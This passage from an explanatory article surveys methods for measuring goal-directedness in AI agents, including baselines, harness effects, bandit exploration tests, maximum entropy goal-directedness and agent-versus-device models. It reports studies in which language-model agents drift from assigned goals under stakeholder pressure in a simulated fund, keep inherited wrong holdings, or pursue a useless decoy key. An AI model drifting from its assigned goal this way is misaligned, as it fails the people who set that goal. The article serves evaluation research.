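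The PPO programs with long training succeeded in 19.6% of attempts but scored 0.287, probably because many tasks reward partial progress.

### Scores that reflect the harness or imitation

Berseth tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with two harnesses, keeping the tasks and the stated goal the same. In the first, the model saw the current grid and had to reply with only the number of an action. It scored 0.023, almost the same as random play. In the second, it had to write two to four sentences of reasoning before choosing, and it scored 0.228. An evaluator who used only the first harness could have concluded that the model hardly pursued the goal, when it mainly needed to reason before acting. ARC-AGI-3's two harnesses produced a similar gap for a much stronger model.

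Even 0.228 may understate what the model can do. Neither harness includes past observations or moves. Replies stop at 100 tokens, so a long explanation could be cut off before the model names its action. The prompt for the reasoning harness still contains the earlier instruction to reply with only a number.

Berseth then trained the same model on 250,000 examples, each giving a grid and the solver's move there but no explanation. The trained model scored 0.447 without written reasoning and 0.444 with it, so the gap between the harnesses shrank from 0.205 to 0.003. Training on 120,000 examples had raised the score without reasoning to 0.354.

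This training rewarded the model for copying the solver's moves, and the score then measured how close its results came to the solver's. The benchmark has separate seeds for training, so memorised layouts probably don't explain the improvement. But a model can learn which move a solver tends to make in a given kind of grid without pursuing the goal itself. The category scores are consistent with this. Compared with the untrained model with reasoning, navigation rose from 0.223 to 0.568, but generalisation, where the rules may be hidden or change partway through, rose only from 0.327 to 0.350. The higher score shows that the model plays better, but three tasks are too few to tell whether it learned the solver's goal or only its typical moves.

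### What to publish with a score

Toromanoff and colleagues could rescore Rainbow against world records because its developers had published its raw score for every game. A report on a language model agent should give readers the same opportunity by publishing:

- **Raw returns** for every attempt, including unfinished ones, and the rules for clipping and averaging them.
- **Both references**, with their raw results on each task. For the floor, readers need to know which actions the random policy chose from and how many times it ran. For the ceiling, they need to know what information the planner had, how long it searched and whether its solutions are provably optimal.
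- **Seeds**, with the number of attempts on each and whether the confidence interval comes from resampling seeds or tasks.
- **The step limit**, because it affects the agent and both references. In easy Atari games such as *Atlantis*, where a good program never dies, thirty minutes of play gives about six times the score of five minutes. Pan advises measuring the planner's result again whenever the limit changes.
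- **The harness**, including the full prompt, what the model can remember, the maximum length of a reply and what happens when the software can't read one. The report should also state whether anyone trained the model on the planner's moves.

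## Ruling out simple rules and competing goals

On an open grid, an agent can match the planner without planning by always stepping into a neighbouring cell that is closer to the goal, counting rows plus columns. Every such move is optimal, so this rule would match GPT-OSS-20B's perfect accuracy on open grids. To show that an agent plans, an evaluator needs tasks on which simple rules fail.

### A dead end that separates a rule from a planner

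```
. . . . .
. # # # .
S . . # G
. # # # .
. . . . .
```

From S, only moving right reduces the distance to the goal. An agent that follows the step-closer rule walks two cells into the pocket and gets stuck at the wall. A planner goes around the top or the bottom and reaches the goal in eight steps.

Success on this grid rules out the step-closer rule, but another simple rule solves the grid. An agent that starts facing right and turns left whenever it can follows the outer wall to the goal in eight steps, as fast as the planner. That rule fails if the evaluator removes the inner walls and puts the goal in the centre, because the agent then circles the edge forever.

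| Policy | Grid with the pocket | Open grid, goal in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Step closer to the goal | Never arrives | Always arrives |
| Follow the wall | Always arrives | Never arrives |
| Planner | Always arrives | Always arrives |

An agent that succeeds on both grids isn't using either rule alone, but it could still combine them by heading for the goal and following a wall whenever something blocks the way. An evaluator can't test every possible rule, but can easily run several, since each takes a few lines of code and no calls to a language model.

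The best simple rule can also replace the random policy as the floor, much as Deb and Krishnan used an ordering rule that ignored the symptoms. On the three-by-three grid with six steps allowed, the rule that picks right or down by coin toss succeeds 78% of the time. An agent with a 90% success rate scores 0.89 against the random floor but only (90 − 78) / (100 − 78), or about 0.54, against that rule. The step-closer rule succeeds every time, as the planner does, so using it as the floor makes the formula divide by zero, and results on the open grid can't show whether an agent does more than follow that rule.

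An average success rate can hide the same problem. Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 mazes and the step-closer rule solves 60. If the agent solves all 60 of those, it has solved only 10 of the 40 mazes that the rule fails to solve. The evaluator should report the 25% success rate on those 40 mazes separately.

### How often random play already points the way

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied a more powerful rule. For each available move, the rule averages the return from making that move and then acting at random until the end of the episode. It picks the move with the highest average.

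The success rates calculated earlier for a random walker show how this works on the three-by-three grid. With six steps left at S, a move right or down leads to a cell from which random play succeeds 11.8% of the time, while bumping into the edge leaves a 5.1% chance, so the rule moves right or down. From the top middle cell, it moves to the centre (21.1%) rather than the corner (16.0%). Choosing moves by these values reaches the goal every time, even though random play itself succeeds in only 8.4% of attempts. The rule also solves the grid with the pocket, because a random walker in the pocket has to come back out before it can reach the goal.

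Laidlaw and colleagues calculated these values exactly for 155 tasks in which each action has only one possible outcome. The tasks were 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen games and 33 grid tasks from MiniGrid, the library that Arghal and colleagues used. Laidlaw's team also trained PPO on every task for five million steps.

| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Rule is optimal | 80 tasks | 24 tasks |
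| Rule is not optimal | 15 tasks | 36 tasks |

The rule was optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks (67%) and in 84% of those that PPO solved. The pattern persists when outcomes are partly random. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) reports that the rule came within 5% of the best return on more than half of the tasks in versions where the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action.

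These results don't show that language models use the rule, since a model has no table of random-play values to consult. The rule accounts for the future, because the random continuations run to the end of the attempt, but it doesn't account for its own later choices. An optimal result on about two thirds of these tasks therefore doesn't show that an agent planned a sequence of moves. The proportion could differ for longer tasks, because Laidlaw and colleagues limited attempts to between 10 and 200 steps.

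A task separates this rule from a planner when a good first move leads to a high reward only if the agent chooses well afterwards. Suppose going left gives a certain reward of 0.3. Going right gives a reward of 1, but only if the agent then makes three safe moves in a row. At each of these moves, one option in four is safe and the others end the attempt. Random play after going right succeeds with probability (¼)³, or 1 in 64, so an agent following the rule goes left and gets 0.3, while a planner goes right and gets 1.

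The effective horizon measures how much lookahead a task requires. Laidlaw and colleagues define it through a program that tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random continuations and takes the first action of the best sequence. With A actions to choose from, the effective horizon is

H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k),

where m_k is the smallest number of continuations that gives the program at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. In the example with the two rewards, k = 4 covers every move on the right, and a single continuation is then enough, so H is at most 4. With k = 3, the last move on the right is still random, so going right is worth only 0.25 on average, and the program prefers it to the certain 0.3 only if a small number of continuations happens to go well.

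H can also be large because random play almost never succeeds. If a single sequence of actions earns the only reward, the exact values still rank the right action highest, but the program needs an enormous number of continuations to estimate them, and H is about equal to the length of the task. H barely grows with the length of the task when every optimal action earns a reward, even if the rewards arrive only at the end. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, H is at most 10.2.

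A high H therefore doesn't make a task a good test of planning, because it may only mean that the goal is hard to find by chance. The evaluator should run the rule too. On a small task this takes almost no extra work, since the equations for the random floor already give the values the rule uses.

### Several references for one slot machine

In a multi-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, whose average rewards it doesn't know. It learns about an arm only by choosing it, so it has to balance exploring uncertain arms against using the best one found so far. Researchers compare agents with four standard policies:

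- Uniform choice picks every arm equally often and ignores the rewards.
- Greedy choice tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the best average so far.
- Upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a bonus for uncertainty to each average and picks the highest total. In its textbook form the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n the number of times the agent has chosen that arm.
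- Thompson sampling draws a plausible average for each arm from its current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest draw.

Suppose that after 50 rounds one arm has averaged 0.55 over 40 tries and another 0.40 over 10. A greedy agent would pick the first arm. UCB's totals for the two arms are 0.99 and 1.28, so it picks the second. The second arm's total is higher because ten tries leave more doubt about its true average.

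Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with greedy choice, UCB and Thompson sampling in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* In their harder task, one arm paid out 60% of the time and the other four paid out 40% of the time. They ran each standard policy 1,000 times and GPT-4 ten times with each prompt. Each run lasted 100 rounds. On their reward scale, always choosing a worse arm averages 0 and always choosing the best arm averages 1, so choosing uniformly at random would average 0.2.

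| Policy | Median reward | Runs that never chose the best arm in the second half | Greedy choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 100% |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 62% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, asked for probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4, most helpful prompt | 0.47 | 0% | 69% |

After 100 rounds with the basic prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward than UCB, although it abandoned the best arm in half its runs. In the other runs, it settled on the best arm early and did very well. Over 500 rounds with the same prompt, GPT-4 earned far less than UCB. An evaluator who compared only the median rewards after 100 rounds would have concluded that GPT-4 explored better than UCB, a policy designed to explore.

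When asked for probabilities, GPT-4 had the opposite problem. It kept choosing all the arms at similar rates and made too little use of what it had learned. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well throughout was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each arm's results and an instruction to reason step by step.

In an easier version of the task, where one arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other three did 25% of the time, greedy choice did well, and so did GPT-4 with most prompts. GPT-4 mostly made greedy choices there, so its high rewards were not evidence that it could explore.

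Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, on multi-armed bandit tasks. They used uniform random choice as the lower baseline and the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm as the upper baseline. The models clearly beat uniform choice. But with ten arms and 50 rounds, even the two larger models tried only 65% of the arms on average, and with twenty arms the largest models tried 45%.

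Schmied and colleagues then asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out the UCB method, calculate the totals and act on them. It identified the right arm in 87% of its answers, but in those answers it chose that arm only 21% of the time and made the greedy choice 58% of the time. They call this a "knowing-doing gap".

A choice counts as greedy if it has the highest total among the arms tried so far, and as optimal if it has the highest total of all. The two can differ only when the best choice is an arm the model hasn't tried. The 58% therefore comes entirely from rounds in which the model calculated the highest total for an untried arm but chose one it had already tried. In another experiment, making the models try every arm at the start brought the largest model almost level with UCB.

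The greedy reference shows that the model fell short because it stuck with familiar rewards, not because it was indifferent to reward. A score between uniform choice and UCB would not have shown this. UCB also wasn't an upper limit on performance, since the two larger models lost less reward than it did. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short test. With twenty arms, UCB has to spend 20 of the 50 rounds trying each arm once.

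All of these models are old or small by current standards. But the five language models that Karim and Keon tested in 2026 also did worse than a basic scripted strategy on the similar problem of choosing which candidates to test in a simulated laboratory.

### Changing the layout but not the difficulty

An agent may score well because the evaluator's layouts happen to suit its habits. The coin-toss rule succeeds in 78% of attempts when the goal is to the lower right. If the evaluator reflects the grid from left to right, the goal is to the lower left and the rule never succeeds. Reflection doesn't change the maze's difficulty, so only the rule's fixed directions can explain the drop.

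Arghal and colleagues applied four such changes to their 300 grids. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it (so that rows became columns) or swapped the start and the goal. Each change keeps the size, the wall density and the length of the shortest path. They compared GPT-OSS-20B's results on each original grid and its changed version using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to go in one direction.

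None of the four changes significantly affected success or accuracy. The smallest p-value was 0.179, for accuracy after swapping start and goal. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model responds to information relevant to the task and not to accidental features of a layout.

The result is good evidence against a strong preference for one direction, but it doesn't rule out a weak one. The model's accuracy on the 50 open grids was already 100%, so those pairs could show only a decline. A confidence interval for the average change would show how strong a preference the test could have missed.

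The test also can't exclude rules that treat all directions alike. Reflecting or rotating a maze doesn't change the success rate of the step-closer rule, as long as the rule breaks ties evenly. An evaluator therefore needs one check for habits tied to particular directions and another for rules that work in any direction.

### Decoy keys and a planner for each goal

A competing goal is harder to detect when the agent can pursue it without taking extra steps. Suppose an evaluator puts a useless key in the top right corner of the three-by-three grid. An agent that is also pursuing the key can go right twice and then down twice, which is one of the six shortest paths to the goal. Every move is optimal according to the planner for the stated goal, so the agent's accuracy is 100%, the same as that of an agent that ignores the key.

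The remedy is to run a second planner for the suspected goal, in this case collecting the key and then reaching the exit in as few steps as possible. The evaluator can then sort the agent's moves:

| | Optimal for collecting the key | Not optimal for collecting the key |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the exit | No evidence either way | Evidence against wanting the key |
| Not optimal for the exit | Evidence for wanting the key | Mistake, or some third goal |

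From S, a move down is optimal only for reaching the exit, while a move right is optimal for reaching either the exit or the key. One move right is therefore weak evidence of a preference for the key, but many such moves can reveal one. An agent that chooses among the optimal moves in each cell with equal probability passes through the top right corner, where the key is, in a quarter of its attempts. If an agent collects the key much more often than that, it either favours the key or habitually goes right first. Moving the key to the bottom left corner distinguishes these explanations, because an agent with the habit would then rarely collect it.

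Arghal and colleagues' experiments with keys show why these controls matter. In their grid with two equally short paths, a model with no preference would take the path with the useless key about half the time. GPT-OSS-20B took it 67.3% of the time, which would be very unlikely by chance in roughly 100 independent attempts. But the model might have favoured that path even without the key. The researchers ran the same grid without the key but don't report how often the model took that path.

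They do report that paths with and without the key overlapped by only 65.6% on average, and take this as a sign that the key changed the model's behaviour. That figure needs a control as well, because two runs on the same grid without a key could also take different paths by chance.

The grid with a key but no door is stronger evidence, because moves towards the key could be errors there. If the model's errors were in random directions, about half would probably go towards the key. Instead, 75% did, so the key seems to attract the model. However, 97.2% of its moves were optimal, so the 75% is based on a small number of errors.

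Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Their prompt is another possible cause. It explains at length how keys work and stresses that the agent must pick one up before opening a door, although these grids have no door. An evaluator could test this by replacing the key with an object that the prompt describes as useless.

To measure how strong the preference for the key is, the evaluator could place it two, four or six steps out of the way and record how often the agent still fetches it. An agent told to take as few steps as possible that regularly takes six extra steps to fetch a useless key has a stronger competing goal than one that collects it only when it is on the way. The same method works for any goal that an evaluator can give to a planner, but it can't detect a goal that nobody thought to include. Formal results also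 show that there are limits to what anyone can infer about an agent's goals from its behaviour.

### Goals that change during a task

An agent may also start with the right goal and later drift from it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested this in a simulated investment fund. The agent trades stocks each quarter, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. Every stock serves one of these goals at the expense of the other.

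The reference policy is the same model with the same goal, run in a baseline condition with an empty portfolio and no pressure to change course. If the model puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks at baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A model that just trades poorly shouldn't get a high score, because its poor trading also lowers the baseline.

The score is biased upward because the researchers count any improvement over the baseline as zero drift. If a model's share were equally likely to be 0.1 above or below the baseline, its average drift would be 0.05 even if its goal never changed.

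In the first test, the model received news reports and emails that favoured the other goal but never told it to switch. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, all four models drifted:

| Assigned goal | Drift scores after 30 quarters |
|---|---|
| Maximise profits | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Minimise emissions | 0.25 to 0.37 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, scored above 0.9 when their goal was profit. They may have treated the emails from the fund's stakeholders as legitimate requests. The most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. A stronger prompt, which called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift significantly in every case.

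An agent can resist pressure without keeping its goal in mind. A rule that repeats last quarter's kind of purchase would also score zero if it started with the right stocks. Arike and colleagues make a similar point, and their second test separates such a rule from an agent that follows its instructions. In that test, the agent first pursues profit for between 2 and 64 quarters as a temporary step and then has to return to cutting emissions, at which point the repeating rule would keep buying the wrong stocks.

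Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially in this test, and drift grew with the length of the profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but it didn't always sell the ones it already had. In the hardest version, the share of wrong stocks in its portfolio was 72 percentage points higher than in the baseline condition. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which describes the model's adherence in this version as nearly perfect.

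Failing to sell is weak evidence of a competing goal. A do-nothing agent would also keep its old stocks after the switch, and it would get a high drift score for buying because unspent money counts as drift. The evaluator should report money in the wrong stocks separately from cash, and new purchases separately from old holdings. Arike and colleagues also asked the models to state their goals at the end. When the switch came without outside pressure, models that had drifted almost always named a mixture of the two goals. With added pressure, some named only profit. These answers fit the trading results, but a model could also have inferred them from its own recent trades.

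Further tests suggest that past behaviour drives much of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length, most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they kept the portfolio but deleted the trading history, drift no longer grew with the length of the profit phase. When they replaced the agent's past replies with meaningless text, drift increased with the number of such replies. Most of the correlations between this effect and the original drift were not statistically significant, and they call this test only suggestive.

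An earlier version of the paper, *Technical Report* (2025), advises against using these tests to compare future models because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well on them. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Inherited Goal Drift* that the pressure test has become too easy. With a strong prompt, all the newer models they tried, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift over 30 quarters.

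Each model then took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had steered away from its assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, although neither had drifted on its own. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version with a 32-quarter temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 returned to it within ten quarters. The other models usually bought the right stocks with new money but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

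Some of that behaviour came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt explicitly required it to use the entire budget, including the value of stocks it already held. Menon and colleagues also started all the takeovers under pressure from a single GPT-4o mini run. Their ten attempts per model therefore show how much the results vary after that one history, but not how the models would respond to other histories.

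## Asking whether a goal explains the behaviour better than chance

The normalised score measures how much an agent achieves. An evaluator can instead measure how well a goal predicts the agent's actions, compared with the null hypothesis that the agent acts at random.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues call their version of this test maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They express a goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. To cover every level of competence, they consider each average utility that a policy could achieve and take the most random policy that achieves it, measuring randomness by entropy.

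The result is a family of policies with a single setting, β. At β = 0, the policy picks every action with equal probability. As β rises, it increasingly favours better actions, and in the limit it takes only the best. When β is negative, it favours worse actions.

MacDermott and colleagues compute these policies with soft value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. There, Q(s, a) is the expected utility of action a in state s. At earlier steps,

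Q_t(s, a) = E[ r + (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q_t+1(s′, a′)) ], summed over a′,

where r is the utility received at that step and s′ is the next state. Ordinary value iteration would use the value of the best next action, while this formula also gives weight to the others. The policy then picks action a with a probability proportional to exp(β Q_t(s, a)).

MEG is the predictive advantage of the best-fitting policy over chance:

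MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(a_t | s_t) − ln(1/A) ) ], summed over steps,

where A is the number of actions and the average is over the agent's own attempts. To find the best β, the algorithm raises it if the agent earns more than the policy does and lowers it if the agent earns less, until the two match.

Suppose an agent chooses among four doors, one of which hides a reward of 1, and picks that door 90% of the time. The best-fitting policy has β = ln 27, or about 3.3. It also picks the rewarded door 90% of the time, and it picks each of the other doors 3.3% of the time. The score is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.033 + ln 4 = 0.95 nats (the unit of evidence when using natural logarithms). The highest possible score is ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

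| How often the agent picks the rewarded door | MEG, nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 0.95 |
| 60% | 0.27 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 |
| 0% | 0.29 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. At 0.95 nats, each choice multiplies the odds of the goal explanation over chance by about 2.6, so ten choices multiply them by more than 10,000.

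### What an agent that avoids the goal scores

With four doors, an agent that never picks the rewarded door scores slightly higher than one that picks it 60% of the time. Avoidance raises the score because the family includes negative values of β. With only two doors, an agent that always picks the wrong one gets the full score of ln 2, the same as one that always picks the right one. It scores much lower with four doors because the hypothesis that it avoids the reward doesn't predict which of the other three it will choose.

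MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the measure shows how unlikely a result is to be an accident. They add that anyone who disagrees can simply make the score negative whenever the agent does worse than random play. Everitt and colleagues' measure does this automatically.

On the three-by-three grid, MEG depends on only two numbers. Each move has one outcome and only arrival counts, so the best-fitting policy is random play with the successful attempts made more likely, all by the same factor. If random play succeeds with probability p and the agent with probability q, then

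MEG = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This assumes that each attempt runs to the step limit and that moves after arrival change nothing. The random success rates calculated earlier give these scores:

| Steps allowed | Random success | Agent always arrives | Arrives 60% of the time | Never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 3.75 | 1.59 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 8.4% | 2.47 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
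| 20 | 50.5% | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

Avoiding the corner is hardly any evidence of a goal with four steps, because random play nearly always misses it too. With twenty steps, avoiding the corner is slightly stronger evidence than always reaching it.

The formula also shows that MEG doesn't solve the problem of ability on such tasks. An agent that sometimes confuses left and right and one that sometimes stops halfway both score 1.59 if each reaches the goal in four steps 60% of the time. MEG is calculated from behaviour rather than returns, but here the only information it uses about behaviour is the success rate.

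### When the evaluator doesn't know the goal

If the goal is unknown, MEG takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues use every function of the state that a small neural network can represent, and adjust the network and β together. The search can stop before finding the best function, so its result is a lower bound.

The evaluator has to choose which variables the utility function can depend on. If these include the agent's own actions, every deterministic agent gets the highest possible score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. Leaving out a variable can hide a goal, so an evaluator who omits keys from the description of a grid could miss an attraction to keys like the one GPT-OSS-20B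 showed.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which the agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without stepping onto the cliff between them. Wind sometimes pushes the agent an extra cell upward. The agent loses 10 points for each step in a cliff cell, gains 10 for each step in the goal, and loses 1 for each step in any other cell.

In the first experiment, the agent acted optimally except for a fixed share of random moves:

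| Share of random moves | MEG, known goal | MEG, unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, as they should. But the known-goal score is very low even with 10% random moves, compared with 37.8 for an optimal agent with a one-square goal in the second experiment. This is probably because policies in the MEG family make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while this agent is as likely to step off the cliff as to take a harmless detour. Its falls lower its average utility, so the best-fitting β is low, and a low β also predicts its good moves poorly. A low score can therefore mean that the agent's mistakes don't follow the pattern MEG assumes.

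The second experiment used optimal agents and made the goal larger:

| Squares in the goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG, known goal | 37.8 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| MEG, unknown goal | 34.3 | 32.1 | 33.6 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the known-goal score fell as the task got easier, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies succeed. The score does fall up to three goal squares, but it rises again at four. The unknown-goal score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the true one does. With one goal square, the unknown-goal score is lower than the known-goal score, even though the network should be able to represent a function equal to the true reward, so the search probably missed the best function.

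### A goal or a mechanism

Behaviour can be far from random without being directed at a goal. A wall-following rule reaches the goal every time on the grid with the pocket, so MEG gives it the same score as a planner. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) replaces the random baseline with a stronger one, a device that reacts mechanically to its surroundings.

Their test grid contains four coloured balloons. The agent explanation is that the system is heading for one of them by the best route, with some probability of a wrong move at each step. The device explanation is that it follows a fixed table that picks each move from its last move and what is in front of it, again with occasional errors. There are about 10^14 such tables. Orseau and colleagues average the probability of the observed moves over all the agents and over all the devices, give each explanation a prior probability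 of one half, and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / (P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)).

The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so the explanation with the lower number predicts the moves better:

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
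| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

Bayes' rule gives the random walker a 92% probability of being a device. But a model that gave every move a probability of one quarter would score 100 ln 4, or 138.6, and predict the walk about 20 times better than the device explanation. The 92% figure is high because neither of the two options is pure chance, so it isn't evidence of a mechanism.

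In another example, a system headed for one balloon and then switched to another. The agent explanation scored worse than the device explanation (92.1 against 64.5, where lower is better), but it scored much better (30.3) once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. An evaluator who assumes a fixed goal could therefore mistake goal drift for the absence of a goal.

The labels don't describe how a system works inside. Orseau and colleagues point out that the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is entirely reactive, yet "it wants to win" describes its play far more simply than a list of the network's weights does.

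### Drawing a whole policy at random

A random walker picks a new move at every step, even in a cell it has visited before. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead draw one move for each state at the start and use it throughout. The three-by-three grid has 4^8, or 65,536, such policies, and only 1,602 of them (2.4%) ever reach the goal, because a policy that returns to a cell repeats the same loop forever. The random walker reaches the goal within twenty steps in about half of its attempts.

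Xu and Rivera compare this draw with another, in which they first pick a random reward function and then take a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. The score is

G = P(policy | optimal for a random reward) / P(policy | drawn at random).

A score of 1 is no evidence either way, and policies that are optimal for many reward functions score higher. In a stricter version, only a few transitions carry a reward. This favours policies that look far ahead and excludes contrived reward functions that could fit almost any behaviour.

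Computing these probabilities exactly is impractical, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of both kinds of policy. If it gives a policy a 90% probability of being the optimal kind, then G = 0.9/0.1 = 9. They tried this on 10,000 random tasks with ten states and four actions. The best clue was whether a policy stayed where it was, which optimal policies did less often. The classifier could therefore misclassify an agent whose goal is to guard its current position as a random draw.

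For language models, Xu and Rivera instead compared copies of LLaMA-2-7B trained on maths problems with feedback on either every token or one random token per answer, as a stand-in for dense and sparse rewards. A classifier using the models' internal activity could distinguish the two groups, even after training on a different set of problems. It also placed models with feedback on ten tokens between them. But neither group acts at random, and the experiment doesn't show that models with sparse feedback pursue goals more, because the classifier may only detect how a model was trained. Xu and Rivera call the evidence preliminary.

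| Measure | Rival to the goal explanation | What "random" means |
|---|---|---|
| MacDermott and colleagues | Chance | A new draw at every step |
| Orseau and colleagues | A mechanical reaction | Errors that both explanations allow |
| Xu and Rivera | An arbitrary fixed policy | One draw for each state, made in advance |

### Two goals with the same best moves

Even overwhelming evidence against chance leaves open which goal the agent has. On the open grid, compare each cell's distance to the goal with its distance from the start:

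```
to G      from S
4 3 2     0 1 2
3 2 1     1 2 3
2 1 0     2 3 4
```

In every cell, the distances to S and G add up to four, so a move towards G is always a move away from S. An agent that wants to reach the goal therefore has the same best moves everywhere as one that wants to get as far as possible from the start. With four steps allowed, perfect play scores 3.75 nats for either goal, and more attempts on this grid can't tell the two agents apart. Moving the goal to the centre would distinguish them, as long as the attempt doesn't end on arrival. The agent that wants to reach the goal would stop there, and the other would continue to the corner farthest from the start.

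Means and ends are also hard to separate. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for goals about that state as for goals about the outcome. So an agent working towards a result next week will look at least as goal-directed towards whatever has to be true tomorrow. *The Veto Variable*, a 2026 paper on human control of AI systems, accepts this limit and treats a high score as proof that some objective fits the behaviour, without claiming that the objective is the agent's own.

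Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that experiments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that the agent sees everything, acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and that the observer is free to design those environments. An evaluator can provide fully visible grids and new layouts. But GPT-OSS-20B makes mistakes in dense mazes, so it does not act optimally, and no finite set of layouts can prove that it generalises perfectly.

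### When the agent's world model is unknown

An agent's behaviour in a new situation can be unpredictable even if the evaluator knows its goal and the agent always does what it believes is best. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this with a medical example. An AI system chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each one works, both for patients with a certain blood pressure and for the rest. The new situation arises when doctors want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to that level.

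In the training data, 40% of patients had that blood pressure naturally. Nobody has observed how the treatments would work for the other 60% if a drug changed theirs. Two models of the world can therefore agree on all the data and disagree about the new situation:

| | Treatment 0 succeeds | Treatment 1 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% |
| Second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model would choose treatment 1, and a system with the second would choose treatment 0. We couldn't predict this difference from their past choices, and both systems have the same goal.

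Bellot and colleagues calculate from the data that the system must believe treatment 1's success rate is between 40 points lower and 80 points higher than treatment 0's. This range is narrower than the −100 to 100 points possible without data, but it doesn't rule out either choice. They also derive an exact condition for when an evaluator can rule out an action. The condition is easier to meet if the new situation was common in the training data, and observing the agent in several environments tightens the bounds. If the evaluator knows that something has changed but not how, they can't use past behaviour to rule out any action.

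These bounds assume that the goal is known. If the system instead pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where the treatment succeeds, the bounds widen to between −64 and 82 points. If there is no known link between the proxy and success, the bounds again exclude no possible value.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) offers a partial reply. It proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must encode a model of its environment in its policy, and an evaluator could in principle reconstruct that model from the policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, though the reconstruction is then less accurate. But the medical system already has a correct model of its training environment, and the ambiguity concerns a different environment.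 The reconstruction would help only if the agent's range of tasks included the new conditions. The 2025 paper also does not claim that the agent uses its model to plan.

### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Their strongest argument is that MacDermott and colleagues start from Dennett's view, on which several goals can be equally justified if each predicts the behaviour well. A score then describes how well the observer's model fits the system, and treating the score as a property of the system contradicts the theory behind the measure.

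They add that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The CliffWorld results support this point, since a narrower goal than the true one fitted the agent's route better. The goal an agent appears to have therefore depends on which candidate goals the evaluator allows.

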